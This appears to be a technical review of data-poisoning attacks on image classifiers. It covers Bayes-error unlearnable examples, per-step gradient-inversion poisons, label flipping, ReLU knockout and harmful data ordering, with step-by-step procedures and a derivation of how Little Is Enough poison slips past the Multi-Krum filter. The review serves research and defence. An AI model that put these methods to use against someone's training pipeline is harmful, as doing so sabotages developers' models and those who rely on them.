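The claim holds here only when the owner alters at least 60% of the images and is allowed to change pixels by about three times the usual amount. At 8/255, the attack seems to do no harm. With 80% of the images altered, accuracy was 90.9%, higher than the 86.5% that Yu and colleagues got from 10,000 clean images alone.

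Yu and Sakuma also compare every result with a single clean figure, so the accuracy drops they report include the effect of having fewer clean images. The larger perturbations still did damage beyond this effect. In a version where the owner knew the collector's clean images, accuracy with 80% of the images altered was 57.8%, almost 29 points below Yu and colleagues' clean-only figure. Seven older attacks, nearly all with the same 25/255 limit, left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% when the same share was altered.

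The choice of destination may have weakened the attack, because the destination network may itself have remained fairly accurate. When 80% of the images have random wrong labels, the correct label still appears on 20% of each class and each wrong label on only about 9%. A collector who gets images from several sources also has a simple defence, which is to train a separate network on each source and discard any source whose network does badly on clean test images. Yu and Sakuma found that this identified the poisoned sources every time.

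Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, did substantial damage within the usual 8/255 limit. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution:

average over x of [1 − (probability of the most likely class given x)]

Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of similar images, using a neural network's features to measure similarity. They then change each image so that its neighbours' labels are more mixed. As a result, the altered images of different classes overlap instead of carrying a clear pattern for each class.

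When the attack altered half of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 69.68%, more than 21 points below the 91.16% reached by training on the clean half alone. This gap is the clearest evidence that small perturbations to images can do more harm than deleting them. In the same test, error-minimizing noise gave 92.51%, slightly more than the clean half alone. Altering half the dataset leaves equal numbers of poisoned and clean images (ε = 100%), the ratio at which Gradient Canceling lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 18 points. When the attack altered every image, though, accuracy was still 28.12%, well above the level to which adversarial poisons reduce it.

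The word "provably" in the title refers only to the theorem's guarantee that the estimated Bayes error of the altered data will not fall. This does not ensure low accuracy on clean test images; random labels also raise the Bayes error of a training set, yet networks can learn well despite them.

### An attacker with a minority of the images

None of these experiments made a network useless by altering a minority of its training images. The lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy with less than half the data altered was about 72%, when the Parameter Matching Attack altered 40% of the images under the 25/255 limit. Attacks that altered 20% of the images with small perturbations left accuracy between 93.5% and 94.1%. The chance-level results from altering every image disappear when even 5% of the images are clean, so they don't indicate what altering a minority can do.

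Altering a minority of the training images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on one class if they include all of that class's images. Yu and colleagues added synthetic noise to every training image in one CIFAR-10 class, a tenth of the data. The network then correctly classified only 2.7% of that class's test images but 94.7% of the others, so its overall accuracy was about 85.5%. If five classes were altered, overall accuracy would be about 48%.

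This is again much like deletion, because a network that has never seen a labelled frog can't identify one either. The attacker would also need to control nearly every image of the class, which is more realistic for someone protecting pictures of their own face. When Yu and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575, the trained network recognised those 50 only 13.6% of the time, but still recognised the others more than 80% of the time.

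## Experiments in which the attacker sends new poison at every training step

The attackers in the last two sections had to finish their poison before training began, and none who controlled only a minority of the data made a neural network useless. Attackers who send false gradients can easily make a network useless, but they can also act at every training step.

Bouaziz and colleagues let an attacker send new poisoned images at every training step, and asked whether these could damage a neural network as much as false gradients can. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved a similar equivalence for convex models, but the question was still open for networks in which every layer is trained.

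### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker knows the current weights, the optimiser (SGD or Adam) and the rule the learner uses to combine gradients, and has an auxiliary dataset. It supplies a share α of each batch, from 1% to 48% in the experiments, but can't see, alter or remove the honest part.

Gradient attacks and data poisoning can be described in the same way. Each batch consists of messages from many sources, which could be data points, machines in a federated system or user accounts. The only difference is that the messages are gradients in a gradient attack and labelled images in data poisoning.

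Not seeing the honest batch is only a modest handicap, because the average gradient of the auxiliary images points in roughly the same direction as the batch's gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the size of the auxiliary dataset made little difference once it was large enough. Knowing the weights at every step is a much greater advantage. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, and use it to find out what poisoned data can do in the worst case.

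The experiments divided CIFAR-10 into training, validation and auxiliary parts and trained a small convolutional network with 1.6 million weights for 50 epochs. They used the learning rate that worked best without poison and ran each setting four times, each with new starting weights, initial poison and division of the data. Trained with Adam on clean data, the network reached 67.1% validation accuracy, far below the about 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches.

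### Three malicious gradients

At each step, the attacker first computes a harmful gradient as if it could send that gradient directly to the learner. Let g be the average clean gradient, which the attacker estimates from auxiliary images, and let p be the average gradient of the attacker's contributions. If the attacker supplies a fraction α of all contributions, the learner's plain average is (1 − α)g + αp.

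In *gradient ascent*, the attacker makes this average point in exactly the opposite direction to g, so that each training step raises the loss. For the average to equal −λg, for some positive number λ, the attacker must send

p = −[(1 − α + λ) / α] · g

At α = 1%, reversing the step at full length (λ = 1) takes a gradient 199 times as long as the clean one.

In the *orthogonal gradient* attack, the attacker makes the average gradient perpendicular to g. A small step in that direction neither raises nor lowers the loss, so training should stall. The attacker still has to cancel the whole clean gradient. At α = 1%, the poison's gradient therefore needs a component opposite to g and 99 times as long, but its component perpendicular to g can be anything.

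*Little Is Enough* comes from distributed learning, where the server may discard extreme gradients. Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg introduced it in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which shows that limited changes to many weights could disrupt training and get past every defence then in existence. In the version that Bouaziz and colleagues used, the attacker sends

p = g − zσ

Here σ contains the standard deviation of each weight's gradient across the clean examples, and z sets the size of the push. The attacker picks the z that shifts the learner's combined gradient the most.

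With a plain average, the combined gradient becomes g − αzσ. The shift grows in proportion to z, so no value of z is best, and any search for one has to stop at some upper limit. The attack is therefore "little" only when a filter forces the attacker to keep z small.

The push also has a constant direction, so it adds up faster than random noise. A standard deviation is never negative, so the attacker always subtracts from the gradient, and SGD moves every weight upward slightly more than it otherwise would. Suppose a batch has 99 clean examples and one poisoned one, and z = 1. The noise in the average clean gradient is about σ/√99, or 0.1σ, while the attacker's push is 0.01σ. After T steps, the noise has added up to about 0.1σ√T and the push to 0.01σT. The two are equal at T = 100, which is less than a quarter of an epoch on a training set of CIFAR-10's size, and after that the push is larger.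 This calculation leaves out the clean gradients, which pull the weights back as the loss rises.

### The Multi-Krum filter

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a learner that filters gradients with Multi-Krum. The user chooses a tolerance f, the largest share of malicious gradients the filter should withstand. Like Krum, Multi-Krum scores each of n gradients by the squared distances to its n(1 − f) − 2 nearest neighbours. It then averages the n(1 − f) − 2 gradients with the lowest scores, which is 88 out of 100 when f = 10%. This makes each training step much less noisy than with Krum, which uses only the lowest-scoring gradient.

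A gradient 199 times as long as the clean average is far from all the others, so Multi-Krum discards it. Little Is Enough can do better than merely avoid notice. Let S be the total variance of the clean gradients, meaning the sum of σ² over all the weights. Two clean gradients both deviate from the average, each in its own way, so the squared distance between them is 2S on average. The malicious gradient lies at zσ from the average, and its squared distance from a clean gradient is

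S + z²S = (1 + z²)S

This is less than 2S for any z below 1. At z = 0.5, it is 1.25S. The malicious gradient then looks more typical than the honest ones, so Multi-Krum ranks it above them.

### What false gradients can do

Bouaziz and colleagues first let the attacker send these gradients directly, as a benchmark. The table gives the validation accuracy, in per cent, of SGD-trained networks at their best epoch.

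| How the learner combines gradients | Attack | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Gradient ascent | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Plain average | Orthogonal gradient | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Plain average | Little Is Enough | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 10% | Gradient ascent | 65.1 | 63.2 | 33.7 | 10.1 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 10% | Orthogonal gradient | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 10.0 |
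| Multi-Krum, f = 10% | Little Is Enough | 41.7 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

Under plain averaging, making 1% of the gradients false was enough for all three attacks to hold accuracy at chance, and using Adam did not prevent this. The reported accuracies are from the best epochs, so the networks never learned anything useful. The orthogonal attack, which is only meant to stall training, did as well as gradient ascent because a network starts with random weights and accuracy at chance, and its accuracy stays there if training stalls from the first step.

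At α = 5%, Multi-Krum almost completely stopped the gradient ascent and orthogonal attacks, but not the Little Is Enough attack. It stopped none of the attacks when α exceeded its tolerance of 10%.

### From stolen images to poisoned ones

Bouaziz and colleagues turned a malicious gradient into images using gradient inversion, a technique others had developed to recover participants' private data in federated learning. A gradient carries a lot of information about the data used to compute it, so sending only gradients to the server protects participants' privacy less than intended.

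With a one-layer classifier, anyone who receives the gradient of a single image can recover the image exactly. For an image x, the gradient for the weights of class j is (pⱼ − tⱼ) · x, where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to class j, and tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient for that class's offset is pⱼ − tⱼ, so dividing the weight gradient by the offset gradient gives x.

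The spy has to search for the images when the network has more layers or the batch contains many images. The spy starts with arbitrary images, computes the gradient they would produce, compares it with the stolen gradient and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer. A perfect match must exist, because real images produced the stolen gradient.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) had already used a similar idea, gradient matching, in a targeted attack. It altered a small fraction of the training images to make a network misclassify one chosen test image, which was itself left unchanged. The attacker had to prepare all the poison before training began.

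In the availability attack, the search runs again at every training step:

1. The attacker draws a batch of auxiliary images and computes their gradients at the network's current weights.
2. From these, the attacker works out the malicious gradient.
3. The attacker takes a set of candidate images and computes the gradient they produce on the same network.
4. Using Adam, the attacker adjusts the pixels to make that gradient serve the attack better, and after each adjustment clips any pixel value outside the valid range.
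5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, then submits the finished images with the rest of the batch.
6. The learner computes gradients from all the images, averages or filters them, and updates the weights.

The meaning of "better" in step 4 depends on the attack. Here m is the average gradient over the auxiliary and poisoned images combined. The cosine of the angle between two gradients, written cos, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

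| Attack | What the attacker minimises | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | cos(m, g) | The mixture points exactly backward |
| Orthogonal gradient | cos(m, g)² | The mixture is at right angles to g |
| Little Is Enough | ‖p − (g − zσ)‖² | The poison's own gradient equals g − zσ |

These objectives differ in how useful a partial success is. Suppose that α = 1% and the attacker has found images whose gradient points exactly backward and is 50 times as long as g. The mixture is then 0.99g − 0.50g = 0.49g, which still points forward, so its cosine is 1, the same as with no poison. The cosine flips to −1 only when the poison gradient is more than 99 times as long as g. Until then, in both gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack, a longer backward gradient doesn't lower the cosine, and the search can lower it only by pushing sideways. With Little Is Enough, every reduction in the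 distance to the target improves the objective.

### Why an exact match may not exist

Unlike a spy reconstructing a training image from its gradient, the poisoner can't be sure that any image would produce the desired gradient. This network has 1.6 million weights, about 520 for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each pixel value could independently control one entry of the gradient, the attacker would need more than 500 images at once to control every entry.

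The network's structure also limits the attacker. If an image doesn't activate a unit, which is common in networks like this one, the gradient is zero for all the weights leading into that unit, so the image can't change them.

With the usual loss for classifiers, no image can exactly reproduce g − zσ, the gradient that Little Is Enough sends. The last layer has ten weights for each input feature, one per class. For any single example, the gradients of those ten weights are proportional to pⱼ − tⱼ. They add up to zero, because the probabilities pⱼ and the targets tⱼ each add up to 1. The same is true of any average of examples, including g. But the entries of σ are never negative, so g − zσ adds up to less than zero across the ten classes. This mismatch doesn't weaken the attack, because the part that images can't reproduce would raise the scores of all ten classes equally, which doesn't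 change the network's answers.

So an imperfect match may be good enough, and only an experiment could show whether it was.

### A test on four squares

Bouaziz and colleagues started with a task small enough to try every kind of poison. They drew 1,000 points from a square, divided it into quarters, and labelled each point by which diagonal pair of quarters it lay in. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, which no linear classifier can solve. They trained a small network on these points. Then, for each candidate point on a regular grid, they gave the point the wrong label, added enough copies of it to reach a chosen α, and ran one further training step.

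At α = 10%, or about 111 copies, the worst candidate reduced accuracy to nearly the level of random guessing in that one step. At α = 0.5%, or five copies, one step was not enough to do this, but Bouaziz and colleagues say that several steps would be.

The test needed no gradient inversion because each point has only two numbers, so the attacker can search the whole square of possible inputs. It shows that a single bad training step can make a trained network useless. But XOR may be unusually fragile, as Bouaziz and colleagues conceded in 2024, because flipping a label on such a simple task can have an exaggerated effect.

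### The result on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, poisoned images did less damage than false gradients, and how much less depended on the attack. At α = 1%, poisoned images made with gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most. The same two attacks had kept the network at chance accuracy when the attacker sent gradients instead. The flat objectives may partly explain the difference, because valid images would have to produce a gradient 99 times as long as the clean one for either attack to work fully.

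Little Is Enough was far more destructive. Bouaziz and colleagues report that with SGD, plain averaging and α = 1%, three of the four runs diverged, and that every poisoned image in them was valid. In a diverging run, the weights grow until the network does no better than chance. Larger weights usually produce larger gradients, which make the next step larger still, so the growth partly sustains itself once the attacker has started it.

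The study presents the accuracies of these runs as graphs without exact figures. One set shows test accuracy with the weights from the epoch that did best on the validation data, and on this measure 1% poison still lowered accuracy significantly. The other shows accuracy with the final weights, after 50 epochs. The choice of weights matters because these networks learned at first, but their validation accuracy then plummeted, and it did so earlier when α was higher. Bouaziz and colleagues note that stopping early therefore limits the damage. The claim that 1% poison reduces a network to random-level accuracy is best supported for the final weights. With false gradients, by contrast, the networks did not reach good accuracy at any epoch.

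An average over four runs can also mislead when some runs diverge and others don't. Three networks at 10% accuracy and one at 65% would average about 24%, which is not the accuracy of any of them. Four runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often the attack works. If each run has the same chance of diverging and three out of four diverge, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 19% to 99%.

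Even so, one diverging run is enough to prove that valid images can make a neural network useless while 99% of every batch is clean. Fowl and colleagues had already pushed networks below chance in 2021, but only by altering every training image. Bouaziz and colleagues were new in doing it with a minority of poisoned data, though they describe their attack more broadly as the first availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning. The only comparable claim they discuss is that of Liu and colleagues, whose attack they say needs at least 80% poison and does less damage.

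The result also depends on the setting. The same poison did not reduce a network trained with Adam to chance accuracy, the attack succeeded against a vision transformer only at a higher α, and tighter limits on the images weakened the attack.

### How much poison this takes

The 1% figure applies to each batch. Over 50 epochs, the attacker makes about half as many images as the clean training set contains, or about 25,000 if the learner trains on all of CIFAR-10. The actual number was smaller because part of the data went to the validation and auxiliary sets, but the proportion is the same. A run that diverges early needs fewer images, because the attacker can stop once the weights are beyond repair.

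Attacks that send new poison at every step are hard to compare with attacks that inject it once, because the amount of poison can be measured in two ways. At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling used 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The per-step attack used a third as much poison as a share of each batch, but up to 17 times as many different images.

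The attacker must also run a separate search for each image, using the network's weights at that training step. Bouaziz and colleagues say the computation this takes kept them from trying larger models and datasets. They leave open how well the attack would work if the attacker could intervene less often.

### Getting past Multi-Krum

When the learner used Multi-Krum, poisoned images could do harm only if they passed its filter. Bouaziz and colleagues counted how often they passed, across all runs and epochs, with f = 10%.

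| Attack | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little Is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Poisoned images based on Little Is Enough passed Multi-Krum more than nine times out of ten, even when there was little poison. With f = 10%, Multi-Krum keeps slightly less than 90% of all gradients, so it kept the gradients from these images at least as often as the average honest gradient. The calculation above predicts this for a malicious gradient close to the centre of the others. The result is also good evidence that the images reproduced the malicious gradient's most useful property, even if they couldn't match the gradient exactly.

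The high figures at α = 20% have another cause: the share of malicious gradients exceeds Multi-Krum's tolerance, so it can't be expected to work. Of 100 gradients, 20 are malicious and 80 honest, and Multi-Krum keeps 88. At least eight malicious gradients therefore get through even if it ranks all of them last.

But a poisoned image that passes the filter may do little harm, because its gradient must be similar to those of honest images and so can move the weights only a little. At α = 5%, Little Is Enough still found images that passed and drastically reduced the network's accuracy. Overall, the filter made networks more robust but slightly less accurate. A learner who uses Multi-Krum on individual examples also has to compute and compare a separate gradient for each one, which ordinary training avoids.

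### Changing only the labels

The images in these attacks can be anything that fits the file format. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the attacker also acts throughout training, but can only change the labels of existing examples and can't alter or add images. However, this attacker sees more than the one in Bouaziz and colleagues' study, including the honest gradients.

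For a one-layer classifier trained on the plain average, they worked out which labels to change. Each image's gradient for class j is (pⱼ − tⱼ) · x, so changing its label from y to c adds x to the gradient for class y and subtracts x from the gradient for class c. Let g_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. The attacker wants the poisoned gradient to agree with the honest one as little as possible, and the gain from a change, apart from a constant factor, is

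⟨g_c, x⟩ − ⟨g_y, x⟩

The best new label for an image x is the class c with the largest ⟨g_c, x⟩, which is the class whose score for that image would fall the most in an honest training step. The attacker calculates the gain from relabeling each image whose label they can change, then relabels the images with the largest gains until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice of labels within the budget does better at that step. The proof covers only a single step, and a choice that looks worse at that step might do more harm later in training.

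A label flip has a limited effect on the gradient, whichever flip the attacker chooses. Flipping the label of an image x adds x to one part of that example's gradient and subtracts it from another, which changes the gradient by √2 times the length of x. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scaled every image to length 1, so flipping 5% of the labels can move the average gradient by at most 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. An attacker who sends gradients has no such limit. But 0.07 may still be enough to disrupt the later stages of training, when the honest gradient is small.

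The paper tests the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a one-layer classifier and a two-layer network, averaging results over six runs. The attack generally lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number of labels at random. Altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The paper describes the damage as substantial but doesn't claim that accuracy fell to chance.

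The damage also depended on how many examples the attacker could choose from. An attacker who could flip a tenth of the labels in half the data often did more damage than one who could flip every label in 5% of the data, although both could change 5% of all labels. The difference was clearest in a test on telling 0s from 1s. A larger pool is more likely to contain the few examples whose labels matter most.

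El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi then replaced the average with two more robust rules. One takes the median for each weight, and the other, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. On the two-layer network, label flipping came close to the damage done by Little Is Enough sent as gradients. They suggest this is because flipped labels on genuine images produce gradients that don't stand out. The comparison slightly favours the label flipper, who can pick the most harmful 5% from a larger pool, while the gradient attacker controls only 5% of the participants. The gradient attacker also used a fixed push of three standard deviations in these tests, without tuning it to each rule, so a better gradient attack might have done more damage.

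## Which conditions the random-level result depends on

All the runs that diverged at α = 1% used a small convolutional network, SGD with plain averaging, and an attacker who could submit any valid image. Bouaziz and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the architecture and the limits on the images.

### Adam instead of SGD

The table gives the same network's best validation accuracy when trained with Adam on batches containing poisoned images, and the epoch in which it reached that accuracy.

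| α | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (epoch 5) | 66.4% (epoch 5) | 66.3% (epoch 6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (epoch 7) | 65.3% (epoch 7) | 66.3% (epoch 7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (epoch 19) | 63.9% (epoch 14) | 65.7% (epoch 10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (epoch 34) | 62.5% (epoch 17) | 62.1% (epoch 22) |

At α = 1%, the poison lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even at 20%, it lowered accuracy by only five or six points, but the network took four to nine times as long to reach its best accuracy. A developer who stopped training after four epochs, which is the right time with clean data, would have had a worse network than these figures suggest.

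The difference is probably due to how Adam sets the step length. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If all gradients became 1,000 times larger, m and √v would both grow by the same factor and the step would stay the same.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and a poisoned batch raises it to 1,000 for one step. SGD moves the weight 1,000 times as far as usual. With Adam's standard settings, the new gradient contributes a tenth of m and a thousandth of v:

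m = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1,000 = 100.9

v = 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 1,000² ≈ 1,001

step = η · 100.9/√1,001 ≈ 3.2η

The step is about three times its usual length. The next 11 or so steps are also longer than usual, because m falls gradually, but the whole episode moves the weight only about as far as 32 ordinary steps. This limit interrupts the cycle in which larger weights produce larger gradients and therefore larger steps. Bouaziz and colleagues give the same reason more generally, saying that Adam normalises the combined gradient, so training can't diverge as abruptly as with SGD.

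The example also suggests why training slowed down. After the spike, √v is about 32, so an ordinary gradient of 1 moves the weight only a thirtieth of a normal step, and v takes thousands of steps to return to its old value. Poison in every batch could keep v high throughout training.

Adam does not protect against an attacker who sends false gradients. Such an attacker kept the same network at about 10% accuracy even at α = 1%. The attacker can choose the direction of the combined gradient, and Adam updates the weights in that direction whether it is harmful or useful. An attacker who can only poison images has much less control over the direction.

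SGD users can also limit sudden jumps with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Bouaziz and colleagues report no test of it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* gives some evidence of its effect in a simulated federated system, where false updates reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.38% to 10.18% in one step. After the same attack, accuracy was 72.07% when the server capped gradients at a length of 10, and 83.14% with a cap of 1. Clipping also slowed ordinary training, so developers can't set the cap as low as they like.

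### Tighter limits on the images

Bouaziz and colleagues compared three feasible sets for Little Is Enough, using SGD and plain averaging. In the loosest, a pixel could have any numerical value, including values that no image file can store. The second contained all valid images, and the third only valid images close to a real one from the auxiliary dataset. The network's final accuracy was higher with each tighter set.

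The third set is the most relevant to a developer who looks at the data, since an image that only has to be valid can be pure coloured noise. But it is unclear how strict the third set was. The paper defines "close" as an L1 distance of at most 32/255. Read literally, this limits the sum of all the changes to an image's 3,072 values, so an attacker could change at most 32 of them by one level each and would have little to choose except the real image and its label. If the limit applies to each value separately, as is usual for unlearnable examples, it is four times the common limit of 8/255 and gives the attacker far more freedom than the literal reading.

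All three sets restrict only the image, so the attacker can still label a frog as a truck. Clean-label poison would have to get past human annotators, and Bouaziz and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Another architecture

The convolutional network in these experiments has two convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. It has no batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNets that rescales each layer's output. The network collapses when its weights grow out of control, so rescaling might well change the outcome, but the experiments include no ResNet.

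Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They trained a very small one, with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and used Adam because developers nearly always train such networks with Adam or something similar. The attacks succeeded less often than on the convolutional network and needed more poison. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack reduced the transformer to chance accuracy once α was high enough, but Little Is Enough only slowed its training. Little Is Enough had been by far the most destructive of the three on the convolutional network trained with SGD.

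Two properties of the attacks may account for this reversal. Little Is Enough depends on a long gradient, and Adam removes most of the benefit of length. Gradient ascent becomes easier as α rises, because the poison's gradient must be more than (1 − α)/α times as long as the clean one to reverse the average. That ratio is 99 at α = 1%, 4 at 20% and about 1.1 at 48%, the highest level in the experiments. Whatever the reason, the transformer result shows that Adam does not always prevent a collapse caused by poisoned images.

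### Early stopping

Bouaziz and colleagues found that restoring the weights from the best epoch limited the damage with all three feasible sets. This defense requires a validation set that the attacker can't poison, as in these experiments, where the attacker poisoned only the training batches.

The developer still has a network with less training than planned. Resuming from the saved weights doesn't help if the attacker continues to poison the data. A system that has to keep learning from new data, such as a recommendation service, can't just stop training.

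### Assumptions that remain untested

Bouaziz and colleagues name several assumptions they did not relax. The attacker reads the victim's exact weights at every step, and nobody knows how well the attack would work if the attacker had to estimate those weights with a surrogate network. Small errors in the estimate could weaken the attack, because the images are made to produce a particular gradient at particular weights.

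The auxiliary images came from the same dataset as the training images. An attacker using images from elsewhere would estimate the clean gradient less accurately, and one with no auxiliary data would need another way to estimate it.

The experiments also don't cover an attacker who adds new poison periodically, such as once a day or once an epoch. This attacker would be more realistic than the one in the experiments, who acts at every step, and stronger than the one in most earlier work, who acts only once.

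Larger models are also untested, because the search for images takes so much computation. A ResNet-18 has about 3,600 weights for each adjustable value in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 520 in the small network. An attacker adjusting one image therefore controls a smaller part of the gradient, which may protect larger networks. But Little Is Enough worked without an exact match, so this protection is far from certain.

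### Gradient inversion with poison added once

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tried gradient inversion with a weaker attacker, who adds images once and never sees the victim's weights. The attacker does know the architecture, the loss function and the training data.

The attack targets a weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). When z is negative, the output and its slope are both zero, so no gradient reaches the unit's weights. If z is negative for every training example, the unit contributes nothing and may never recover. Researchers call this "dying ReLU", and a network with many dead units can learn less.

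The attacker begins by putting a private copy of the network into a bad state, in one of two ways. The first is to train it on real examples in a harmful order:

1. The attacker takes a pool of 5,000 training images.
2. For each image in the pool, the attacker restores the original weights, trains the network on the images chosen so far plus this one, and adds up all the weights in one layer.
3. The attacker keeps the image that gives the lowest total and repeats step 2 until the list is long enough.

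The inputs to a ReLU layer are usually zero or positive, so lower weights make negative sums more likely. The method is slow because choosing 100 images takes about 25 million training updates, each on a single image.

The second way is "soft knockout", from *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* by Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019). They showed that an attacker can make many of a network's units output zero by rearranging its initial weights, without changing their values. The attacker gathers the lowest weights of one layer, most of them negative, into the same units, which then output zero. In the next layer, the attacker matches the high weights with these units and the low weights with the active ones, so that the second layer outputs zero too. Doing this to half of each layer blocks training completely, so Grosse and colleagues used milder versions that would attract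 less attention. Accuracy on MNIST then reached only about 50%, compared with more than 98% normally. The change is hard to notice because the overall statistics of the weights stay the same.

The attack by Grosse and colleagues requires control of the victim's starting weights. In the new attack, the rearranged network exists only on the attacker's machine. There, the attacker picks a digit, computes a reference gradient for it, and uses gradient inversion to make synthetic images whose gradients point the same way. The attacker adds 200 of these images, all labelled as that digit, to the 60,000 real ones. The victim shuffles all the images and trains a new network from its own random weights.

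Such images are not guaranteed to harm the victim, because an image's gradient depends on the weights and the victim's network may never come near the attacker's bad state. In the MNIST tests, most of them did some harm. With images from the ordering method, nine of the ten digits left accuracy at about 86–88% after five epochs, compared with about 96% for clean training. With soft knockout, eight of the ten left it at around 87%.

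In the other conditions, accuracy recovered or barely fell. Images labelled as 9 did almost no damage when they came from the ordering method. With soft knockout, accuracy stayed low for three epochs and then jumped nearly to the clean level. For soft-knockout images labelled as 6, accuracy jumped from about 87% to 94–95% in the fifth and last epoch. Li and colleagues also added 200 images for every digit, 2,000 in all. This did less lasting harm than 200 images of one digit, since accuracy was back near 96% by the end with both methods.

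One possible explanation is that the poison made the network fail on a single digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that misclassified every example of one digit and got 96% of the others right would score about 86%. Accuracy would then recover suddenly when the network learned that digit. The paper gives only overall accuracy, so this is a guess. If it is right, making the attack more effective against that one digit could never reduce overall accuracy to chance.

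The paper reports accuracy but no count of dead units, so it doesn't show that the crafted images killed ReLU units. It also compares the poisoned networks only with cleanly trained ones. A control with 200 images of random noise under one label would have shown how much the gradient inversion contributed. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed, so some of the differences between digits may be due to chance.

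Even so, the effect is large for ε = 0.33%. Gradient Canceling used nine times as much poison to lower the accuracy of a three-layer MNIST network by 6.10 points. The networks in the new study also learned with Adadelta, which, like Adam, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. But the late recoveries suggest some of the damage was temporary.

### Reordering clean data

Li and colleagues also used the harmful order alone as an attack, placing the chosen images ahead of the rest of the training set without adding any data. With 100 images at the front, accuracy after five epochs was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. Using 20, 50 or 75 images lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Each condition was run only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

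Their attacker arranged at most 0.17% of the training set. In an earlier ordering attack, Shumailov and colleagues rearranged the whole set in every epoch after the first. They tested two versions, one that changes only the order of complete batches and one that also changes which examples share a batch. The table gives the range of test accuracies over four harmful orders, such as from low loss to high. AGNews is a collection of news articles in four categories.

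| Dataset and network | Normal order | Complete batches reordered | Examples rearranged between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These results are from each network's best epoch. When the attacker rearranged examples between batches, both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks performed near chance in almost all later epochs. The text classifier was harder to damage.

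Order matters because each step starts from the weights that the last one left behind. Let gⱼ be the gradient of batch j and Hⱼ its Hessian, both at the starting weights θ₁. After N batches, SGD arrives at approximately

θ₁ − η · Σ gⱼ + η² · Σ Hⱼgₖ

where the second sum covers every pair in which batch k came before batch j. The first sum is the same in any order, so the attacker can change only the second. That sum is small when all the batches look alike, as randomly drawn batches usually do. Sorting the examples by loss fills some batches with hard examples and others with easy ones, which makes the batches differ much more. This is why rearranging the examples did more damage than moving complete batches around.

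Because of the factor η², the attack depends on the learning rate, and Shumailov and colleagues found that the rate must be high enough for it to work. They trained their CIFAR-10 network using Adam with a rate of 0.1, which is 100 times the usual default. The network still reached 90.5% accuracy without an attack, but it may have been easier to disrupt than one with ordinary settings. Adam didn't prevent the disruption, probably because this attacker chooses the contents of every batch, so there are no randomly ordered examples to counteract the harmful ones.

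The result depends partly on ordinary development practices. When the pipeline drew new batches and new random crops of the images in every epoch, reordering complete batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most about 1.6 points, but rearranging examples between batches was still destructive.

The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's weights. Shumailov and colleagues ranked the examples with LeNet-5, a much weaker network than the ResNet-18 under attack, and did as much damage as when they used the victim's own losses. For this attack, a surrogate only has to sort examples roughly by difficulty, so the result is weak evidence that a surrogate would also work for gradient inversion.

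Interfering in a single epoch can also do lasting harm. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered batches from low to high loss in only the tenth epoch, the network was still three percentage points less accurate at epoch 100. In the worst case, where each batch contained only one class, the network lost most of what it had learned and had not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

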